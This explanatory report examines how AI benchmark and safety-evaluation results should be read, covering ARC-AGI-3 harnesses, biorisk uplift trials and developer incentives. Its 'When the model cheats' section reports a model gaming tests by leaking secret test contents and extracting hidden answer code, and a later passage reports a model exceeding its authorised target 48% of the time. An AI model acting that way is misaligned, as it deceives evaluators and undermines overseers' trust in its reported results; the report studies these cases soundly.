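ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The table gives the scores on the benchmark's semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

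| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline figures are the best results from each harness, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort on both, the gap is slightly smaller, 62.7% against 98.6%. Effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and very little with the Provider Adapter, which was also cheaper at every level (roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000). Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 range from 17.5% to 99.9%, so a report that omits the harness and effort level could cite very different figures without stating anything false.

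ARC Prize now labels and reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. A review that tracks progress across companies should use the Standard score, while a review of what people could do with Astra should give more weight to the Provider Adapter score. Neither score shows how Astra handles open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

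Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW itself had published it without a caveat. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The correct comparison still shows a very large improvement, with Astra scoring eight times as high as Sol.

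### When the model cheats

Even when the model, harness and tasks are fixed, the tester has to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that included its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

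METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. When METR left them out, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

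Each way of handling cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them all as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out changes what the test measures, because Sol cheated on particular tasks.

The longest estimates also go well beyond what the test can measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a figure of 270 hours is mostly extrapolation. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using the same marking rule might get a different result.

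METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluation can therefore depend on the developer's own results, and a review that cited METR's conclusion as wholly independent would be exaggerating. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

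### Before and after safeguards

A model's scores with and without its safeguards measure different things, even if every other condition is the same. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain why governments need both. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm someone could do by stealing the model or getting round its protections, while tests with them estimate what a user can get from the model as the company offers it.

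If a government sees only that a model refuses dangerous requests, it cannot tell whether the model is harmless or is dangerous with good safeguards. A harmless model may be safe even if the company publishes its weights, while a dangerous one that reliably refuses may be fit for sale through an API only if the company keeps the weights secret and protects them from theft. A test of ability alone doesn't show whether the model refuses dangerous requests. If it readily tries to help with them but lacks the ability, the company may be able to release it, but should improve the safeguards before building a stronger model.

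Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models would rarely refuse. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so on ability alone they would have looked almost equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with only 10–15%.

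Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough. The sample was small, at 39 requests, and GPT-4o had written the requests itself, which may have affected its result. Still, the two models' results differ enough to show why a single score can be misleading.

Companies could object that one convincing argument for safety should be enough, since refusals hardly matter if a model cannot do anything dangerous, and hidden abilities may seem irrelevant if it always refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the tests should also help governments prepare for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. A more practical objection is that a company may have to build a version without safeguards just for the test, which creates a security risk. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this.

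Their early 2025 survey of company reports found that few developers gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Google reported only on safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models for tests on weapons, without saying how often it refused, and gave no results for the safeguarded one. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, a model supposedly "without guardrails" kept refusing requests. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.

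Outside testers, including the UK institute that now helps run the international report, worked mostly with models that had safeguards. This has partly changed. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, and Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 covers models with and without safeguards.

Even prominent claims can be ambiguous about test conditions. In announcing Astra, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. It is unclear from OpenAI's sentence whether Astra's safeguards were also off. If they were on, they could account for some or all of the improvement, and the comparison would not support OpenAI's claim that Astra itself is better behaved.

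### What a review should find out before it repeats a score

Most of what a review needs would fit in a footnote or a table note, and a developer that ran the test already has it:

- which version of the model the developer tested, whether that version is on sale, and whether its safeguards were on
- which harness and tools the model had
- how much computing it used, how many attempts it got at each question, and how the developer combined them
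- which questions the developer used, how many it left out, who owns them, and whether the developer had seen the answers
- how it scored cheating, refusals and technical errors
- how many complete runs it made, whether the figure is an average or the best of them, and the margin of error
- who ran the test and when, and whether any score beside it came from the same conditions

Bengio's note could have covered most of this for o3 in two sentences: "OpenAI reports that an unreleased version of o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath problems using a very large amount of computing, and 10% or fewer in a second result. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and nobody outside the company has yet confirmed either figure." When a developer won't supply the missing details, a review can still print the score, but it should list those details as undisclosed and avoid using the score to rank the model against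 others.

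## What does a developer's "could not rule out" tell a government about biological weapons?

Test conditions become harder to check when a company combines many results into one judgement. According to the international report's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to a new model in 2025 because they could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. Governments may well act on that judgement, so they need to know what kind of evidence the companies had.

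### Three decisions and three possible claims

Each company took this step for the first time. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI applies its "High capability" label to models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its tier for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons. Google DeepMind acted on an early-warning alert.

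An official could take these decisions to mean that the models are dangerous, that the companies' tests did not show them to be safe, or that the companies chose to be cautious. The companies' statements support the claims about testing and caution but do not establish that the models are dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they lacked definitive evidence, and an early-warning alert should go off before a model reaches the level of concern.

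A company can say that it "could not rule out" danger on much weaker evidence than it would need to show that a model is dangerous. To show danger, someone has to find that people get much further towards a weapon with the model than without it. A company may be unable to rule out danger only because a score came close to a limit, or because the tests were too easy to tell strong models apart. It could also truthfully say this if it had run no tests.

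How cautious a company is depends on what is at stake as well as on the evidence. A company would have good reason to add filters whether it put the chance of its model helping someone start a pandemic at 1% or 20%. A government can therefore infer very little from the decision to add them about how likely the company thinks the danger is. Anthropic called its own decision a "precautionary and provisional action". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes that statement and asks whether the company's tests supported the decision.

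Anthropic at least published enough for outsiders to discuss the question. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers from July of that year, lists an experiment with human participants for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI's uplift study dates from 2024 and used an older model.)

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. In a rule-out test, a model that misses a fairly low target is safely below the capability threshold. In a rule-in test, the target is higher, and a model that reaches it consistently has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. For Opus 4, the company concentrated on rule-out tests, so when the results weren't reassuring enough, the natural conclusion was that it "could not rule out" that the model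 had crossed the threshold.

Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's limit was 27, and an older Claude model had scored 18. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned Opus 4 over three days. They saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but they also saw the model make critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

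The results on two longer virology tasks were more concerning. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. The 83% was its best result from five attempts, which makes it weaker evidence, but it was still above the 80% limit. Anthropic wrote only that the two results increased its level of concern.

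Anthropic also ran the uplift trial that the international report relies on. Groups of 8–10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which the company chose for comparison because they are the easiest alternative to get. Other participants could also use a Claude model without safeguards, along with its extended reasoning and research tools. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

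The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, compared with 42% ± 11% for people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each AI group's average score by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant, with or without AI, had critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and both models were under that limit. The company released Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections but considered Opus 4, at 2.53, too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. In this trial, "could not rule out" therefore meant that the model was under the limit, but not by enough for the company to be comfortable, and another company could have reported the same result as a pass.

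The groups were also too small to show whether the model's true ratio is above or below 2.8. Anthropic does not define its "±". If it is the standard deviation among the nine or so people in each group, each group's average is uncertain by about four percentage points, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.8 and 3.6. If it is the uncertainty of the average, the range is wider.

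Anthropic's upper limit was an uplift of 5, which it thought would create significant additional risk, but if the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan gives a ratio of only 4. *Claude 4 You* points out that five times 25% is 125%, and includes a reply conceding that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic gives an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, but if it means a score of 80%, a model could reach it. On the ratio alone, the trial could reassure Anthropic or fail to reassure it, but no result could have put a model over the upper limit.

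Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. It also says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes the result as "substantial assistance". "Substantial" is a fair description of a rise from 25% to 63% on a written task. But the report calls this a "real-world uplift study", which could easily lead readers to think it involved laboratory work, and it does not mention the critical failures. It also criticises earlier studies for their small samples and calls for larger ones, but does not mention that this study had only 8–10 people per group.

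### A trial in a laboratory

One such study came out in the same month as the report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) help beginners with practical work. The study recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After four hours of training in how to use AI, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

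The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials in a fully equipped laboratory and had a list of goals, but no protocols or human help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The team had planned for success rates of roughly 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference, although a reader might conclude this from the title of an online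 commentary, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*.

Most of the other measures favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a result on a measure chosen in advance. The estimate also applies to a typical laboratory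 task, not the whole job of making a virus.

The upper end of the interval is still useful to a government because it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely, at least when beginners with little training in AI use mid-2025 models in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Who paid for it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, funded the trial along with two non-profits, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other technology companies for help with design and operations. Outsiders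 ran the trial, but the international report's asterisk rule would not flag the industry's funding or assistance.

This is almost certainly the study that the *International AI Safety Report* described as pending. The report says that the Frontier Model Forum had jointly funded a study of novices and had not yet published the results. It cites the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, which describes a large laboratory study funded with Sentinel Bio. Hong's study has the same funders and design. The Forum's description mentions "a leading multimodal AI model", while Hong's participants could choose between several, but plans often change before a trial starts. A government that relied on the February report therefore had Anthropic's positive result from a writing exercise, and only a note that a laboratory study was under way.

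### Why the trials do not contradict each other

Hong's trial is not a replication of Anthropic's, because too much differs between them.

| | Anthropic | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Groups of 8–10 | 77 with AI, 76 without |
| Task | Write a plan in up to two days | Do laboratory work over eight weeks |
| AI models | One Claude model, safeguards removed | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, safety classifiers off |
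| Main measure | Average score on a rubric | Share of people completing all three core tasks |
| Result with AI | 63% (Opus 4) | 5.2% |
| Result with internet only | 25% | 6.6% |

The models overlap, since Hong's participants could use Claude Opus 4, but switching off safety classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges) does not necessarily give people the same model as removing all its safeguards. The ratios are also not comparable, because Anthropic compared average marks and Hong compared chances of success, even though Anthropic's 2.53 falls just inside Hong's interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

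Several explanations fit both sets of results. AI may help people much more with writing a plan than with carrying one out. Beginners may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. Hong's trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. The scoring may also matter, because a half-finished plan earns credit under a rubric, while a half-finished experiment earned none on Hong's main measure.

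There is some evidence for each. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that a demonstration can teach laboratory skills better than text can. People with AI became less convinced that it was useful as the weeks passed, and 40% of them never uploaded an image to it. The AI group's lead at almost every intermediate step suggests that the main measure missed some real progress.

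In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. This makes it less likely that novices are generally unable to get useful answers from AI, and more likely that their difficulty lies in the practical work. But the problems were already stated in the benchmark questions, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what the problem is.

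A better trial could separate these explanations by having the same people plan a harmless project and then carry it out, with and without AI. Assessors would give credit for partial progress at both stages, and the tasks would have to be easy enough for a fair number of people to finish. If AI improved the plans but not the laboratory work, practical skill would be the main obstacle. If it improved both, Hong's trial was probably too small or its main measure too strict. Adding a group with much more training in using AI would show whether poor use of the models was holding people back.

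Even a clear answer about novices would leave two gaps. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner, and neither trial studied experts. Laboratory uplift also doesn't translate directly into risk, because an attacker still has to want to cause an outbreak, get the materials and avoid being caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Hong's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a guess, and although a doubling would be very serious, it is much less than a fivefold increase.

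### Beating 94% of experts

Both reviews also report that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a member of the team behind Hong's trial, the experts answered questions in their own specialties, which makes the result more impressive. But the experts' average score was only 22.1%, as Anthropic notes, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong.

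The *International AI Safety Report* says o3 outperformed the experts "at troubleshooting virology lab protocols". In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists. Taken alone, the California wording could mean that o3 is better at virology in general, including hands-on lab work. The international wording is better because it names the skill the test measured.

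The international report goes a little too far in using the result as an example of AI providing "tacit knowledge", the practical expertise that people usually gain only in a laboratory. The test shows that o3 can answer written questions about laboratory problems. A beginner also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and follow that answer. Hong and colleagues similarly observe that experts write such questions, in technical language that novices may not have. A model can therefore beat 94% of experts on the test while only 5.2% of novices with AI finish the core laboratory tasks.

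A high score on this test had not been enough to make Anthropic add safeguards. Anthropic set its limit at the experts' average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed it, but the first model the company released under ASL-3 was the later Opus 4. By then Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it no longer helped to separate safe models from worrying ones.

Epoch AI found that AI systems had also quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests used for biological risk, though it did not count the virology test among those largely saturated. Once every new model scores too high on the available tests to rule out the danger, developers will have to say "could not rule out" about all of them. A government will then learn more from the phrase about the state of the tests than about a particular model.

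### From "could not rule out" to "has reached"

Anthropic made a stronger claim in its 2026 system cards. In September the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. In 2025 it had said only that its tests could not rule out a similar level of ability. The 2026 claim is about what the model can do, so a government should expect positive evidence for it, preferably from people attempting realistic tasks. Hong's trial cannot confirm or refute the claim, because its participants used models from summer 2025.

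Anthropic also concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. This time the company is not erring on the side of caution, and if it is wrong, the model may have weaker safeguards than it needs.

The Opus 4 card shows how thin some of the evidence for such a conclusion can be. Anthropic was confident that the model fell below ASL-4, the level that covered help for state weapons programmes. It based this partly on automated tests, including a creative biology test it considered only weak evidence, and partly on one outside expert who had talked to the model over two days. The biological exercise in the November 2026 card had 16 participants, more than Anthropic had in each group in 2025 but only about a tenth of the number in Hong's trial.

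## Does a developer's stake in the result make it less believable?

Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached the threshold for known biological weapons but not the one for new weapons. The company's interests don't push these two judgements in the same direction, though a government might want to discount both because Anthropic sells access to the model.

### What developers gain from their own results

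Developers have an interest in hiding danger. A bad result can delay a release, attract regulators or force a company to add safeguards that annoy its customers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has worked in other industries. Public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Even when a company gives outside assessors private information, it can heavily influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many developers invest substantially in safety.

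Anthropic's chief executive listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the company's principles in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Outsiders can't check a principle, though, and opinion inside a company may be less settled than its published documents suggest. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, but outsiders can't easily assess these sources, who may have their own reasons for talking.

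Developers can also gain by announcing that a model is dangerous, because the warning advertises the model's abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding security flaws. It gave access to 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this marketing through fear. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared it to building a bomb, telling people you are about to drop it on them, and offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

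Altman has used similar language himself. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes that he has spoken repeatedly of existential risks from AI, signed letters about human extinction and told Congress that the technology needed regulation. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its own controls in August, partly over "critical" cybersecurity risks from its unreleased Astra model. Altman's argument for discounting Anthropic's warning about Mythos would also apply to OpenAI's warning about Astra.

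Warnings can also influence regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means using rules to shut out competitors that can't afford to comply. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei replied that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

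Amodei gave a fuller answer when Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn reports that he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it is less convincing for a rival just above the exemption limit, which would have to comply with less money than Anthropic. A company that wants to avoid regulation has the opposite interest, because it gains by reporting that its models are harmless.

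Finally, a company may want to look responsible. According to HotNews.ro, Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which he presents as the more safety-minded company. Altman suggested that fear is an effective argument for people who want to control AI because they consider themselves the trustworthy ones. A company with such a reputation gains from finding some danger, which makes its tests look serious, and also from reporting that its safeguards work. Amodei says that warnings are not the main cause of public distrust, and that AI companies can't win trust back with "a glitzy marketing campaign". He thinks the most accurate criticism is that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He may be right about the industry's reputation, but warnings could still help Anthropic's.

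Most of the accusers have stakes too. Altman sells a competing product, and Sacks is a venture capitalist and a political opponent of the regulation Anthropic supports. Their accusations are about motive, but a company can profit from a true warning. A government deciding how much to discount a result needs to know how the motive could have changed what the company reported.

### Does an admission deserve more trust?

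Courts and historians often give extra weight to an admission against interest, a statement that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. System cards include some of these admissions. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, and it had no obvious reason to make that up. A claim that a model is frighteningly capable is a weaker example because it also advertises the model.

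Suppose a government is considering 1,000 models, 200 of which are dangerous, so any one model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. Developers test them all. The test detects danger in 80% of the dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. It is therefore positive for 160 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones, and negative for 40 dangerous and 720 harmless ones.

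If the developers report honestly, a positive result raises the chance of danger to 160 in 240 (66.7%), and a negative result lowers it to 40 in 760 (5.3%).

If developers hide danger by reporting half their positives as negatives, the reported negatives include 120 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones, so a negative lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 13.6%. A positive still raises it to 66.7%, because the developers have hidden the same share of true and false positives.

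Suppose instead that developers report a quarter of their negatives as positives to advertise their models. This adds 10 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones to the reported positives. A reported positive now raises the chance that a model is dangerous to only 170 in 430, or about 39.5%, while a reported negative still lowers it to 5.3%.

| How developers report (invented figures) | Chance of danger after a reported positive | Chance of danger after a reported negative |
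|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| Half of positives reported as negatives | 66.7% | 13.6% |
| A quarter of negatives reported as positives | 39.5% | 5.3% |
| Unknown, with each of the above equally likely | 51.9% | 8.6% |

The usual rule that admissions against one's own interest are especially believable is only partly right here. When developers tend to hide danger, their admissions of danger are more believable than their denials, but only because the denials become less believable. The admissions are no more believable than the same result from an honest developer. When developers tend to play up danger as advertising, their admissions become less believable and their denials do not.

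Biased reports still carry information. A positive result from developers who exaggerate still nearly doubles the estimated chance of danger, from 20% to 39.5%. A reported result is worthless only in extreme cases, such as when developers report every positive as a negative. The estimate then stays at 20% whatever the test found.

The example assumes that developers choose at random which results to change. If a developer instead hid its borderline positives and admitted only the overwhelming ones, its admissions would be more reliable than the table suggests. Developers can also distort results in subtler ways than reversing them, such as by choosing an easier test or describing an alarming score as inconclusive. A government doesn't know how often developers do any of this, so it can't calculate the right discount for a real system card.

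Reviewers can work out which of a company's claims need an independent check. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's negative finding on new weapons spares the company the cost of stronger safeguards, so the main worry is that it might be concealing evidence to the contrary. Its positive finding on known weapons advertises the model's skill in biology but also commits the company to safeguards that some customers dislike.

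What a company does after a warning is also evidence. A company loses almost nothing by giving a warning in an interview, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos in April. Restricting access can make a product more desirable, so even these steps could benefit the companies commercially. If a company gives up a lot, it probably believes its own result or fears the consequences of ignoring it. That doesn't make the test any better, because a company can sincerely believe the result of a bad test.

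### Company-sponsored studies in medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsorship affects results, because companies and independent researchers often study similar products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those that had other sponsors. A risk ratio above 1 means an outcome was more common in the manufacturers' studies.

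| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

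The first figure means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company studies would. That is a noticeable bias, but a doctor can still learn something from a company study.

Cochrane found no difference between manufacturers' studies and others in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The manufacturers' studies were also more likely to have satisfactory blinding, meaning that the people involved did not know who was getting which treatment. Cochrane concluded that standard checks for bias can't explain the gap. Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases". A well-run company study can therefore still favour the company, perhaps because of the question the company chose or the treatment it used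 for comparison. Some of the gap could also be innocent, if companies mainly fund trials of products that already look promising.

Comparing the results with the conclusions is easier. Conclusions matched results less often in the manufacturers' studies, so a reader should look at the figures before the summary. For example, a government can use the group averages from Anthropic's 2025 biology trial without accepting the company's view of how much uplift is tolerable.

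Governments can't use the Cochrane figures to work out how much to discount AI safety tests. The closest medical equivalent to a test for danger is a study of harms, and the review has only four papers on those, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Cochrane describes the harms results as "similar", but an interval that wide is compatible with a large bias in either direction. The better-supported finding concerns effectiveness, which corresponds more closely to an ordinary capability score. In AI, the same test can measure both capability and danger. A high score for finding software flaws can impress a bank's security team and also worry a government, whereas a drug company never benefits from evidence that its pill is more poisonous than expected.

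### Glyphosate

Official reviewers can use many of the same company studies and still disagree, as they have over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency considers it "not likely" to be carcinogenic, and the European Union's assessors found that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen.

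IARC and the regulators both relied mainly on industry-sponsored animal studies of glyphosate, because little else was available. In *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) found only one published study that tested glyphosate itself for cancer in rats, and it showed no significant increase in tumours. IARC took the industry-sponsored studies from summaries that regulators had published in 1993 and 2004. The EU assessors read the full reports and also accepted five studies that were not in those summaries.

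Tarazona and colleagues took part in the EU assessment and are defending it, but their paper gives enough detail to show where the EU assessors and IARC disagreed. In one company study, 4 of the 50 male mice on the highest dose developed a blood-vessel cancer, compared with none in the other groups of 50. The result was statistically significant in a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, but not in a pairwise test, which compares one dosed group with the undosed animals. IARC counted the trend as evidence of cancer, but the EU assessors set it aside, partly because 4 in 50 was within the range seen in untreated mice.

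*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, which reports on a scientific workshop, attributes much of the disagreement to this choice and notes that the EPA's guidelines treat a significant result in either kind of test as enough to reject chance as the explanation. Requiring a significant result in both tests makes it easier to miss a real effect, but accepting one in either will produce more false alarms, especially across many studies and tumour types. The EU assessors worry most about these false alarms.

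Company funding doesn't explain this part of the dispute, because IARC found its evidence of harm in the companies' own data. IARC could reanalyse those data because the regulators had published tumour counts for each dose, not only the companies' conclusions.

Funding looks more important in the research on whether glyphosate damages DNA. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the tests that the two bodies cited. Of 52 company tests on pure glyphosate, one was positive (2%), compared with 35 of 52 published tests (67%). For weedkillers as sold, which contain other ingredients, none of the 43 company tests was positive, compared with 49 of 65 published tests (75%).

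The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that companies hid results. The two groups often used different tests. More than half of the company tests were for mutations in bacteria, while 27 of the 29 tests for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate came from the published literature. Journals may also prefer positive findings. The EU assessors argue that some positive results in mice came from injected doses close to the lethal level, where general poisoning can damage DNA. Benbrook also has an interest, because he has worked as a paid expert witness for people suing over Roundup. Still, his figures show how a company could, without falsifying anything, compile a reassuring record by repeating a test that seldom finds a problem.

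Benbrook adds that the EPA looked mostly at pure glyphosate and ordinary exposure through food, while IARC gave more weight to commercial weedkillers and to people who work with them. The workshop did not consider this a main reason for the split. When the AI model tested differs from the one on sale, there is a similar question about whether the results apply to the product people use.

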